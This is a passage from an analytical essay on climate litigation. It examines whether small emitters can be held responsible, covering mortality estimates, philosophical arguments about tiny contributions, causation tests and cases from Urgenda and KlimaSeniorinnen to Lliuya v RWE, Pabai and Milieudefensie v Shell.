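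A negative number means the extra warming would save lives on balance, for example if milder winters prevented more deaths than hotter summers caused. The negative estimates lie below the 10th percentile, so the extra warming would probably cause more deaths than it prevented, though this is not certain. Current policies point to warming well below 4.1°C, so 1,200 is a better guide than 2,500.

Bressler counts only temperature-related deaths. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, also considered hunger, disease, violence and migration, and estimated roughly one future death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of CO2 when it burns, so the Dutch gap would cause about 3,000 deaths over one to two centuries. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Parncutt assumes that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon would cause about a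 billion premature deaths, with a likely range of 300 million to 3 billion. His result doesn't confirm Bressler's number, but it suggests that the true figure is more likely to be in the thousands than in the tens.

Nobody could detect these deaths in mortality statistics either, since Bressler's higher figure works out at about 31 a year and some 60 million people die annually worldwide. But a ministry that approved a dam expected to kill 1,200 people would persuade few people by saying that the deaths would be too few to show up in world statistics. An effect can be large enough to matter even when variation in other things makes it undetectable.

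Even an effect that matters may cost too much to prevent. With deaths included, a tonne of CO2 does $258 of damage in the hotter scenario of Bressler's model and $158 in the cooler one, so 11 million tonnes do between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion. A State that could show that the cut would cost much more than that would have a serious argument, though a different one from the drop-in-the-ocean defence. The Dutch State did not make this argument, and the District Court noted in 2015 that the State had not claimed the order would impose an undue burden.

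### The same argument in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada (2021) considered the "no measurable harm" argument when deciding whether the federal parliament had the constitutional power to set minimum national standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions. Parliament had that power only if, among other conditions, a province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside its borders. Alberta argued that climate change is an inherently global problem, so no single province's emissions cause measurable harm to the others.

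The majority rejected Alberta's argument in paragraph 188, saying that each province's emissions are clearly measurable and contribute to climate change, and that Alberta's logic would apply equally to every source of emissions everywhere. The first reason does not quite meet the argument, because Alberta had denied that the harm was measurable. To get from measurable emissions to measurable harm, the court needed the link between tonnes emitted and warming.

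The court's second reason also depends on that link, because an argument that excuses everyone can still be true. If a motion needs five votes to pass and receives ten, each voter can truthfully say that it would have passed without them, even though the ten together passed it. The court's reply would not work against these voters, but it works against emitters because total warming is the sum of what each source adds. If every source added nothing, the planet would not have warmed. It has warmed, so some sources must have added to it, and since each tonne adds about the same amount, they all did.

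The majority supported its view with rulings from other countries (189). In Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency (2007), the US government argued that rising emissions abroad left no realistic prospect that American cuts would mitigate climate change. The US Supreme Court answered that a domestic cut would slow the growth of world emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". In 2019 a New South Wales court rejected a coal company's claim that its mine would make no meaningful contribution to climate change, reasoning that the problem consists of many individually small sources.

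Another part of the Canadian judgment fits less well with this reasoning. To show that the provinces could not solve the problem by cooperating, the majority pointed out that between 2005 and 2016 emissions fell by 22% in Ontario and 11% in Quebec but rose by 14% in Alberta and 10.7% in Saskatchewan, so Canada's total fell by only 3.8% (184). It said that cuts in a few provinces would not help to address climate change if increases elsewhere offset them (183). This is very close to the inaction argument. Ontario's cut still lowered the total unless it caused Alberta's increase through carbon leakage, which the majority discussed separately (186). The constitutional conclusion requires only that the remaining provinces could not meet Canada's targets by themselves, and the three that had left the joint climate plan produced 71% of the country's emissions.

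A contribution above zero may not be enough under a law that requires more, such as the US Clean Air Act. Legal Planet's *The Emperor's New Endangerment Theory (Part II)* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency argued that it could regulate a pollutant under section 111 of the act only after finding that the sources in question contribute significantly to harmful pollution. The power sector had previously counted as significant because it produced more than 3% of US carbon emissions. The administration now wanted to compare a US sector with the whole world's emissions, which makes the sector's share much smaller although its emissions are the same. The sector's contribution is physically above zero, but whether it is "significant" depends on the statute and on the total a court uses for comparison.

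### The philosophers' dispute about tiny contributions

Moral philosophers had been arguing about small contributions to large harms for decades before Urgenda sued. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that turns up the current on a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end up in agony, though none of them can feel the difference any one torturer makes. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore effects just because they are imperceptible. He also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

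The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued the opposite for individuals in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He could find no moral principle that forbids taking a fuel-hungry car out for a Sunday drive just for fun. He compared the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of heavy rain. The quart does not cause the flood, and nobody can trace any storm or drought to the drive.

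If the drive emits 20 kilograms of CO2, then on Bressler's higher estimate it causes about 0.0000045 deaths, or one death for every 220,000 drives. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that such numbers should count. In one of his examples, a butcher orders more chickens only after selling a crate of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 leads the butcher to order another 25 chickens. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will do so should expect to add one chicken to the butcher's orders on average. Kagan also claimed that every case of collective harm works like this. If the torturers' victim goes from comfort to agony, some press of a button must make a difference he can feel, so each torturer risks being the one who makes it.

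Julia Nefsky disputed this in a reply published the same year. She argued that the boundary between comfort and pain is vague, so a victim can pass from one to the other without any single press making him feel worse. If so, there may be no decisive press, and Kagan has not refuted a torturer who says his own press makes no difference. In later work she suggested that an act can help prevent a harm without making a difference to it, as long as the harm might still occur partly because too few people act in that way. Mark Budolfson also objected to Kagan that real supply chains have slack. A shop that throws away unsold chickens may not respond to one purchase, so the chance of triggering a bigger order can be far smaller than one in 25.

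The courts' physical argument depends on Kagan's conclusion that a contribution may do harm in expectation even if nobody can observe its effect, but not on his disputed claim that this is true of every collective harm. Nefsky's objection depends on vague sensations, such as a slight increase in pain. Physicists can calculate how much CO2 warms the planet whether or not anyone feels it, and whether someone dies in a particular heatwave is not vague in that way. Budolfson's objection would apply if something in the climate system absorbed small contributions without any effect, but the near-linear relationship the IPCC reports between cumulative CO2 emissions and warming is evidence against that.

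Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion would not have helped the State either. He was writing about one driver, and he thought the duty to address global warming fell on governments. The Dutch gap is also equivalent to about 550 million of his Sunday drives each year. His comparison with the flood fits the climate poorly because it assumes the flood will happen in full with or without the quart, whereas each tonne of emissions makes global warming slightly larger.

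Parfit's principle about sets of acts would matter if a contribution made no difference at all, because a court could then still hold the contributor responsible for its part in what the group did. The Dutch Supreme Court's principle of partial responsibility is a similar idea with a legal basis.

### The two conditions behind the premise

The first condition is that contributions add up, so each has its effect regardless of the others. The IPCC has high confidence in the near-linear relationship between cumulative CO2 emissions and warming while the world as a whole is still adding CO2 to the air, but little evidence that the same ratio would apply if people removed more CO2 than they emitted. Additivity alone also does not answer the substitution argument.

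The second condition is that there is no range of warming within which a little more does no harm. Suppose many polluters each add a millimetre to the water behind a dyke. If the dyke will break at 600 millimetres, one millimetre more or less makes no difference when the water is certain to stop at 300 or certain to reach 900. But if the dyke is equally likely to break at any height up to 1,000 millimetres, and the water will reach 1,000, each millimetre has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one that breaks it. If the flood would destroy 1,000 homes, the expected damage from each polluter is one home.

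Bressler's model has something close to a threshold. It projects a roughly constant 100,000 temperature-related deaths a year below 2°C, but more than four million at 4°C. If the world were certain to stay below 2°C, emitting a few million tonnes more or less would hardly change the number of these deaths, though it would still change the temperature. The claim that no reduction is negligible is therefore better supported for temperature than for deaths, because the number of deaths a reduction prevents depends partly on how much everyone else emits.

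The Supreme Court also called 430 and 450 parts per million "critical limits", but the facts before it did not describe a safe zone below those concentrations. Had there been one, Dutch emissions would have mattered only if the world ended up at or above a limit. Some consequences were already happening at about 1.1°C of warming, and the risk of abrupt and irreversible climate change rises at a steepening rate between 1°C and 2°C. The State accepted those facts.

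## Proving causation when many emitters cause one harm

Each tonne of CO2 adds a little warming and, on average, a little harm, but claimants sue over specific problems, such as a house below a swelling lake, a lost harvest or a government that lets a known danger grow. The judge has to decide whether the defendant's conduct is closely enough connected to that problem. How close the connection must be depends partly on whether the claimant wants an order to reduce a danger or compensation for a loss.

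### The but-for test

Judges usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. The test works well when one driver hits one pedestrian, but gives strange results when several people cause one harm. If two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, so under the test neither caused the damage.

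Greenhouse gases raise a different difficulty, because no single emitter's contribution would be enough to cause the harm, and removing any one leaves nearly all the danger in place. Whether an emitter passes the test then depends on how the claimant describes the harm. Suppose warming has made a flood 50 centimetres higher, and a company produced 0.4% of the emissions. Without the company, the flood would still have happened, but the water would have been two millimetres lower. The company therefore caused two millimetres of the flood's height but not the flood itself. In *Constructing the causal chain*, a June 2026 companion to the London School of Economics guide on corporate defences, Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues report that scholars disagree on whether a single emitter can satisfy the test, and that courts do too.

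The second description is even harder to apply to a storm, which either happens or doesn't. Survivors of Super Typhoon Odette, which struck the Philippines in December 2021, are suing Shell in the United Kingdom. According to Columbia Law School's *Can Europe's Largest Emitters Be Sanctioned for Climate Harm?*, they rely on research which found that climate change more than doubled the likelihood of the storm. Suppose warming raised the yearly chance of such a storm from 1% to 2%. Half of these storms would then not have happened without warming, so the probability that the world's emitters together caused any one of them is 50%, and a claimant in a common-law court has to show more than 50%. For a company with 0.4% of emissions, the probability is far lower. Without its emissions, the yearly chance of the storm would have been about 1.996%, so the probability that they made the difference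 is 0.004 divided by 2, or one in 500.

Legal theorists have proposed an alternative called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A contributor is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. In the example of the motion that needs five votes and gets ten, no voter passes the but-for test. But each belongs to some group of five that would have carried the motion and would have failed without them, so all ten are causes. The two people who lit the fires also pass the NESS test. Applied to climate change, however, the test would probably count everyone who has ever driven a car as a cause, so a court that adopted it would need another rule to exclude trivial contributors.

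### The real-prospect test in KlimaSeniorinnen

Human rights judges can avoid much of this difficulty because they ask whether a state did enough to protect people, rather than who caused a given loss. The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, complained that heatwaves endangered its members and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention.

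The court separated four causal questions (paragraph 425):

1. whether emissions cause climate change;
2. whether climate change threatens people's rights;
3. whether a state's acts or omissions harmed particular people;
4. how much responsibility falls on one state when many contribute.

The judges took the first two as settled, mainly because no government had challenged the findings of the UN's climate science panel. On the others, they accepted that the link between one state's failures and the harm is "more tenuous and indirect" than with local pollution, but held that a strict but-for requirement could not decide the matter (439). Each state's share of responsibility depends on its own capabilities, not on what other states do (442), much as the Dutch Supreme Court had held in Urgenda.

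Switzerland produces roughly a thousandth of world emissions, and the court found that the Swiss government had implicitly made a "drop in the ocean" argument. The court answered in paragraph 444 that it "need not be determined with certainty that matters would have turned out differently". A state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

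This real-prospect test comes from cases unrelated to climate. The court cites, for example, O'Keeffe v Ireland (2014), about a girl whom a teacher sexually abused in the 1970s at a school where the state had no proper system for receiving complaints. Nobody could prove that such a system would have protected her, but it might well have done.

The test fits climate change slightly less well. A complaints system had some chance of sparing the girl the whole harm, whereas a Swiss emissions cut has practically no chance of averting a heatwave but is almost certain to make heatwaves very slightly milder. The court must therefore have been relying on the words "mitigating the harm", and it didn't say how much mitigation is enough. It did cite the UN climate convention, which calls on states to minimise the causes of climate change without guaranteeing a noticeable effect. If any reduction counts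 as mitigation, hardly any emitter is excused under the test for being small. A defendant could still show that the test isn't met by proving that others would emit everything it cut, because the cut would then have no prospect of mitigating the harm.

The ruling is narrower in two other ways. Four women who had also complained as individuals lost because they did not meet the especially high threshold the court set for individual victims of climate change. Each state is also responsible only to people within its jurisdiction (443). On the same day, the court dismissed a case by six young Portuguese who had sued 32 other countries as well as their own.

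### Contribution and the right to sue in the United States

In American federal courts, causation comes up before the merits because a claimant needs standing, the right to bring a case. The claimant must show an injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable ruling would probably relieve.

Massachusetts, which had lost coastal land to the rising sea, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency did not deny that emissions and warming were linked, but argued that its decision contributed too little to the state's injury for a court to hear the complaint. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority said that a government step can be open to challenge in court despite being small, since governments rarely solve large problems all at once. It added that American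 transport emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1999, over 6% of the world total, and that this was a meaningful contribution by any standard. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that the case concerned only new vehicles, which accounted for a fraction of that 6%, and that Massachusetts could not trace any lost land to the emissions that regulation might have prevented.

The state also had two advantages that most claimants lack. Congress had given people a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision, which relaxes the usual requirements for standing, and the court said that a state deserved special consideration. The Alaskan village of Kivalina had neither advantage when it sued ExxonMobil and other companies for damages. In 2009 the judge held that the villagers lacked standing because they could not trace the erosion of their coast to those companies.

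In Juliana v United States (2020), 21 young people asked the court to order the federal government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The appeal judges found enough evidence of causation to go to trial, since the United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, partly with the help of federal subsidies and leases. But the claim failed because two of the three judges thought such a plan was beyond a court's power. They also doubted that an order against one government would relieve the claimants' injuries, since the claimants' own experts said this required transforming the energy system of the country, if not of the industrialised world. The dissenting judge answered that slowing the harm would be enough relief.

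Juliana shows the difficulty claimants face under this rule. If they ask for something modest, the defendant can say it won't relieve the injury, and if they ask for enough to make a noticeable difference, a court may say it has no power to order it. Small requests have done better. In Held v Montana, sixteen young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing the environmental effects of projects. Montana argued that striking down the law would not affect the climate. In December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by six votes to one. The majority held that they could enforce their state constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment against Montana without waiting for everyone else to stop polluting. Because Montana's own law had caused the injury to that right, the judges did not need to find that the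 ruling would affect the climate.

### The International Court of Justice on breach and reparation

In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice separated the duty to prevent harm from the duty to pay for it. A state is responsible as soon as it breaches an obligation, even if nobody can show that the breach caused damage. Causation becomes relevant when an injured state claims reparation, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury.

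The court split causation into two questions. The first is whether climate change caused an event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is how far the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state, which a court has to establish on the facts of each case. Walker-Crawford and colleagues summarise the opinion as finding that the link is more tenuous than with a local source of pollution, but not impossible to identify. The court did not specify how large a contribution must be or how to divide a loss among contributors, and its opinion is not binding. But separating the two questions removes much of the causation argument from a claim about a government's duty to cut emissions. If Switzerland or Montana breaks such a duty, it cannot defend itself by arguing that no particular flood can be traced to the breach, because the claim does not seek compensation for a flood.

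### How tort law divides a joint harm

Claims for compensation usually rest on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Judges in tort cases had found ways around the but-for test long before the first climate lawsuits, mostly to help workers and patients who had clearly been wronged but could not prove who was responsible or how much harm the wrong had caused.

In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a British steelworker fell ill from silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines that his employer had negligently left without working extractors, and the rest, probably most of it, came from a process that involved no negligence. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from those machines had materially contributed to the disease. It said that any contribution counts as material unless it is too trivial to matter legally.

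Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002) went further. The victims had contracted mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Scientists could not tell whose fibres had started the cancer, so the victims could not prove that any one employer had contributed to it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In a later case, the court held an employer liable for adding only 18% to the risk a woman already faced from asbestos in her town's air.

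Market-share liability, which the Supreme Court of California adopted in Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), deals with a similar uncertainty. The claimant had developed a tumour because of a drug her mother took while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and after so many years she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each then had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills. A company with 30% of the market would pay 30% of the damages in every case, although it had probably caused all of the injury in 30% of cases and none in the rest. Over a thousand cases, its total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused.

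The choice of rule matters a great deal to both sides. Suppose a flood does €1,000,000 of damage. Companies A, B and C produced 40%, 25% and 10% of the emissions behind it, and a now-bankrupt company produced the other 25%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | The victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, if the flood would have come without any one company | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Each company pays its share | €400,000 | €250,000 | €100,000 | €750,000 |
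| Each company is liable for the whole, and they split the bill in proportion | €533,000 | €333,000 | €133,000 | €1,000,000 |

Under the last rule, the victim may demand the whole sum from C, which then has to recover what it can from A and B. Companies fear this rule most, but the claimants in the main European cases have asked only for the defendant's share.

Dividing liability by share suits emissions better than it suited the Californian drug. Only one manufacturer made the pills that harmed a given patient, and the court used shares because nobody could find out which one. CO2 mixes in the air, so every emitter contributes to every harm that warming causes, and its share reflects its actual contribution. It is less certain which total a court should compare the defendant's emissions with. The Bundestag's *Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, a briefing by the German parliament's research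 service, puts RWE at 0.38% of the world's industrial CO2 emissions or 0.24% of all CO2 emissions. For protective works costing €5 million, RWE's share would be €19,000 or €12,000.

Shares this small make individual claims hardly worth bringing. Thirty-nine Pakistani farmers are suing RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials in Germany over the 2022 floods, with losses that Columbia Law School puts at about €1 million. At 0.38%, RWE's share would be €3,800, or less than €100 per farmer. But a company that loses one such case should expect others. Walker-Crawford and colleagues cite an estimate that climate change adds $143 billion a year to the cost of extreme weather worldwide, and 0.38% of that is over $500 million a year.

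### Lliuya v RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, brought the leading claim for a proportional share when he sued RWE. His house in Huaraz is below Laguna Palcacocha, a glacial lake that burst in 1941 and killed several thousand people. By 2009 the lake held over 17 million cubic metres of water, more than before the disaster. Pipes lowered the level, but by February 2016 the volume had risen again, to 17.4 million. Lliuya's lawyers said about 7 million would be safe.

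Lliuya sought money to prevent harm, not damages. He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a property owner demand that whoever is interfering with the property stop or remove the interference, and argued that it covers a threatened flood. Since RWE could not remove 0.38% of a flood, he asked it to pay that share of the cost of lowering the lake. He originally put RWE's share at 0.47%, which Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* (2026) equates with about €17,000, while the school's earlier post gives about €21,000 at 0.38%. Those figures imply total costs of about €3.6 million and €5.5 million, so the estimated cost of the works seems to have risen while the share fell.

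The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim against RWE in December 2016. The higher regional court that heard the appeal, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm, sets out the Essen court's reasons in its *Urteil* (2025). The Essen judges said the alleged danger of flooding would exist even without RWE's emissions. They also said that the world's emissions had mixed so thoroughly that no particular harm could be assigned to one emitter, and that even a large emitter's share was too small to increase the consequences of climate change significantly.

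Lliuya replied that in cases of cumulative causation the judge should ask whether the danger would be smaller without the defendant's emissions, not whether it would be gone. Even if industrial emissions had caused the whole 10.4 million cubic metres above the safe level, which is more than Lliuya claimed, RWE's share would be about 40,000 cubic metres. Removing it would leave over 17.3 million in the lake, so the Essen judges were right that the danger would remain. Lliuya was also right that the danger would be slightly smaller, and he wanted RWE to pay only a correspondingly small share of the cost.

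The appeal judges in Hamm sided with Lliuya on this in November 2017, when they decided to hear evidence, and again in their final judgment on 28 May 2025. RWE had argued that no linear chain led from one emitter through the climate system to one lake. Slides by Klein (2025) quote the court's answer that, on Lliuya's account, the steps follow from RWE's emissions almost linearly, without chance events, and can be calculated using physics. Foreseeability also mattered. The court held that a company of RWE's size should have known since the mid-1960s that its emissions contributed to warming. It also held that having permits for its power stations was no defence, because section 1004 concerns the interference with property, not whether the activity behind it is lawful.

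German law also requires that a contribution increase the risk significantly, and the court disagreed with the one in Essen about what to measure. According to the Bundestag briefing, it compared RWE's emissions with those of other emitters. It noted that RWE had described itself as Europe's largest emitter of CO2, and that the largest single emitter in the world emitted only about ten times as much. RWE is one of the largest emitters by this measure, whereas no emitter would be significant if it had to be able to prevent the flood alone.

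The court's approach leaves unclear how large a share of emissions must be to count as significant. A company with a tenth of RWE's emissions might or might not meet that threshold, and a motorist surely would not. A limit is necessary, but it leaves part of every loss uncompensated. According to Columbia Law School, 108 corporations account for about 52% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution, so even if all of them paid their shares, victims would recover only about half of their losses.

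Lliuya lost because the court found the flood risk to his house too low. Section 1004 protects an owner only against an imminent interference, and the court required a sufficiently clear risk to his own house within the next 30 years. Its experts put the probability at about 1%, or roughly one in 3,000 per year. Lliuya's experts had estimated a much higher probability. Critics object that the court's experts left out floods triggered by falling rock and relied on historical data, although warming is making such floods more likely. Walker-Crawford and colleagues point out that the court's own analysis indicated a substantially higher risk for people living nearer the river. A neighbour there might therefore have got further with the same argument.

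Because the claim failed on the flood risk, the judges never examined the scientific evidence connecting RWE's emissions with the melting of the glacier. Their discussion of liability fills some sixty pages and is the most thorough by any court, but the result did not depend on it. The court also refused leave to appeal, so Lliuya could only challenge that refusal through a complaint to the Federal Court of Justice, the law firm CMS explains in *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*.

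### Sharma and Pabai

Australian judges have twice considered small contributions to climate change in negligence cases, and the claimants lost both times. In Sharma, eight teenagers tried to stop the environment minister from approving a coal mine extension. Burning the extra coal would release about 100 million tonnes of CO2, which the trial judge took to mean a further one eighteen-thousandth of a degree of warming. He nonetheless held in 2021 that the minister owed Australian children a duty to take reasonable care not to injure them. His main reason was that the climate may have tipping points, past which warming feeds itself, and even a tiny increase carries some risk of triggering them.

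Three appeal judges reversed this in March 2022, each for his own reasons. Chief Justice Allsop thought the duty would have made courts decide questions of high policy. He also found it disproportionate to expose the minister to liability for heatwaves, fires and floods that might harm every child in the country, when a single approval adds so little to the risk. Justice Beach found that the link between the approval and any injury was not close or direct enough, and that there was no limit to the number of possible claimants. Justice Wheelahan was not persuaded that the mine would foreseeably be a cause of injury, as negligence law uses the term. The teenagers did not take the case to the High Court.

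Sharma was a claim to prevent harm, and such claims usually do better, but the teenagers sued in negligence, where a duty of care brings liability for all the resulting damage. The human rights claimants in Strasbourg did not have that problem.

Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai come from Boigu and Saibai, two low-lying islands in the Torres Strait near Papua New Guinea. They sued the Australian government on behalf of the Torres Strait Islanders, claiming that the weak emissions targets it set from 2015 onwards had contributed to the flooding of their burial grounds and the loss of their way of life. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Wigney accepted most of their facts. He found that climate change had ravaged the islands, and that the government had paid scant regard to the best available science when it set its targets in 2015,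 2020 and 2021. But he dismissed the claim on four grounds:

- Emissions targets are matters of high policy, for which the government owes no duty of care in negligence.
- Even if it did, a reasonable government could weigh economic and political considerations as well as the science.
- The islanders had not proved that the weak targets materially contributed to their harm.
- Australian law does not compensate people for losing the ability to practise their culture.

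The third ground is the drop-in-the-ocean defence, framed as an argument about causation. The judge accepted that the additional emissions would have had some effect on the climate, including in the Torres Strait. But they had raised the global temperature by an "extremely small and almost immeasurable" amount, and he could not find on the evidence that this contributed materially to any harm the islanders had suffered. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it was also disputed whether the targets had affected Australia's emissions.

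The result differs from Lliuya, even though Australia's share of world emissions (roughly 1%) is more than twice RWE's, because the two courts counted different emissions. A claimant in negligence can complain only of harm caused by the defendant's failure to take reasonable care, so Justice Wigney counted only what Australia had emitted over a few years because its targets were too low. Section 1004 does not require fault, so the Hamm court could count everything RWE had emitted over decades. A large emitter may thus escape liability in negligence because most of its emissions were reasonable, like the steelworks dust that was not caused by negligence.

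Part of the judge's reasoning is questionable. He stressed that the targets could not be shown to have affected "one small region during one short period of time". The short period does reduce Australia's share of the harm, but the size of the region does not. A country that caused a thousandth of the warming caused about a thousandth of its effects, whether on a small island or a continent. A small region suffers less in total, so the sum owed is smaller, but the claimants would be asking for compensation only for that region.

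Justice Wigney added that his findings on causation did not justify the targets. He quoted a climate scientist who had told the court that each contributor's effect is very small and probably undetectable. The scientist had compared the drop-in-the-ocean argument to that of a taxpayer who stops paying because the government would never notice. The comparison shows why a state should have a duty to cut emissions, but not why Australia should compensate the islanders, because one person's unpaid tax does not harm any identifiable citizen.

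The islanders have appealed. In their *Outline of Submissions* (2026), filed in the Federal Court of Australia, they argue that the judge should have inferred a link between Australia's targets and its emissions and was wrong to treat the resulting contribution as trivial. In the Commonwealth of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026), the government accepts that it should do what it can to reduce emissions but opposes all six grounds of appeal. The parties were still lodging submissions on 20 July 2026, according to the court's *Notice of Filing* (2026). Winning on causation will not be enough, because the islanders must also overturn the ruling that the government owed them no duty.

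### Claims that no court has yet decided

By Walker-Crawford and colleagues' count, claimants have filed more than 80 cases since 2015 asking large emitters to pay for climate harm. Until this summer, the best known of these without a ruling on causation were in New Zealand, Switzerland and Belgium.

The New Zealand case will not go to trial, which would have begun in April 2027. Mike Smith, a Māori climate leader, sued seven companies that together account for about a third of the country's emissions. He sought injunctions requiring them to cut their emissions, and no money. The Court of Appeal threw out his claims in 2021, but the Supreme Court reinstated them in February 2024. It reasoned that courts had long held each polluter proportionally liable when several discharged sewage into the same waterway, and that causation was a matter for the trial. It found only that Smith had an arguable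 case, not that the companies had harmed him, and it did not set aside any time limit or threshold on how small a defendant could be.

On 18 August 2026 New Zealand's parliament passed an act, by 67 votes to 53, that bars courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions, in pending as well as future cases. The explanatory note to the *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* (2026) refers to the Supreme Court's remark that parliament had not displaced tort law in this area, which the act now does. According to Verfassungsblog, we will probably never find out whether the emitters harmed Smith. The act leaves the emissions trading scheme in place, but according to Columbia Law School, neither that scheme nor any other New Zealand climate law compensates victims.

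In December 2025 the Cantonal Court of Zug in Switzerland allowed four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari to proceed with their case against Holcim, which they hold responsible for 0.42% of the industrial greenhouse gases emitted since 1751. The company and its predecessor released an estimated 7.15 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1950 and 2021, enough to cause about 0.003°C of warming on the UN climate panel's best estimate, or roughly seventy times the effect of the Australian mine. Holcim argued that its share was too small for a ruling to make any difference. The court replied that by this logic national climate measures would be illegitimate too, since no single country can stop climate change. It also held that the islanders could choose which large emitter to sue and did not have to sue them all. The court decided only that the case could be heard. The islanders still have to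 prove that Holcim's emissions caused their losses, but Holcim's appeal on admissibility goes to the canton's higher court first.

In Belgium, the farmer Hugues Falys is seeking €135,000 from TotalEnergies for harvests lost to a storm, heatwaves and drought between 2016 and 2022, and an order that the company cut its emissions by at least 60% by 2030. He attributes up to 0.9% of historical industrial emissions to the company. If the €135,000 is his whole loss, a court that divided it by share would award him at most about €1,200, so the order would matter far more to him than the damages. The Commercial Court of Tournai accepted the case on 18 March 2026 but suspended it until 9 September to await the Paris ruling on the same company, which came in June.

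Legislators elsewhere may still block claims like these, whatever the courts decide about causation. In May 2026 Bavaria proposed a federal law that would bar private claims over the climate effects of emissions the authorities had permitted at the time. It would reverse the Hamm court's ruling that RWE's permits were no defence, and it would probably end the Pakistani farmers' suit. Germany has not enacted it. In the United States, more than thirty cases brought by states, cities and tribes may depend on Suncor v Boulder, in which the Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether federal law overrides state-law climate claims.

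## The argument that a competitor would sell the fuel instead

When claimants ask a judge to make a company sell less fuel in future, the company can accept what the courts have said about small shares and still argue that the order would achieve nothing, because a competitor would sell the fuel instead. The strength of this substitution argument depends on the replacement rate, the fraction of the fuel the company stopped selling that others would supply. Milieudefensie v Shell has tested the argument more thoroughly than any other case. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental organisation, and several allied groups won in the District Court in 2021 and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2024. The two courts disagreed about the economics less than those results suggest, because the first considered mainly the oil that Shell pumps and the second mainly the oil that it buys from others and resells.

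### The District Court's reasons in 2021

On 26 May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell's parent company to cut the group's CO2 emissions by a net 45% by the end of 2030, from 2019 levels. The order covered scopes 1, 2 and 3, so it included the emissions of motorists who burn Shell's petrol. According to the English text in Milieudefensie's *Verdict Climatecase Shell* (2021), Shell had to achieve the cut in the group's own emissions, but only had to make a serious effort to cut those of its suppliers and customers. The court said that Shell might have to give up new investments in extraction or limit its production, but left it free to choose the means, which later worked against the claimants.

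Shell argued that the order would have no effect, or would even be counterproductive, because competitors would take Shell's place. The court replied that this would not help Shell even if it were true, because of the weight of the interests at stake and Shell's partial responsibility for the emissions it can control and influence. It added that every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget.

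The point about the carbon budget fails if competitors would replace every barrel, as the court was assuming, because emissions would not fall and the budget would have no more room than before. The point about partial responsibility can still hold, because it concerns what Shell does rather than what the world emits. Similarly, a dealer in stolen bicycles cannot defend himself by showing that the thieves would have found another dealer. But courts punish the dealer for something he has already done. A court that orders a company to change its future conduct in order to protect people has more reason to ask whether the change will protect them.

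The District Court also doubted Shell's assumption of perfect substitution, in which others replace its sales one for one. It found that Shell's historical examples all predated the Paris Agreement, and that Shell's expert report, by Mulder, seemed to consider only business as usual. Mulder had left out scenarios in which other oil companies also invest less, whether voluntarily, under pressure or because investors withdraw. He had also ignored the link between producing less and emitting less. As evidence of that link, the court quoted the UN's Production Gap Report, which cites studies finding that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region leads to 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels consumed worldwide over the longer term.

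The court added, in a single sentence, that other companies also have to respect human rights. If every oil company has the same duty as Shell, a competitor can replace Shell's oil only by breaching its own duty, and a judge might reasonably refuse to excuse one company on the assumption that the rest will break the law. But this gives little reason to expect that competitors will hold back, because state-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil and a Dutch court is unlikely to issue orders against Saudi Aramco.

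Shell also argued that governments must set the rules before private companies can act, and that counting customers' emissions shifts a problem of society as a whole on to energy companies. The court accepted that others were responsible too, and that nobody knew whether they would meet the Paris goals. It held that Shell still had to do its part, which meant more than watching developments in society and obeying local regulations.

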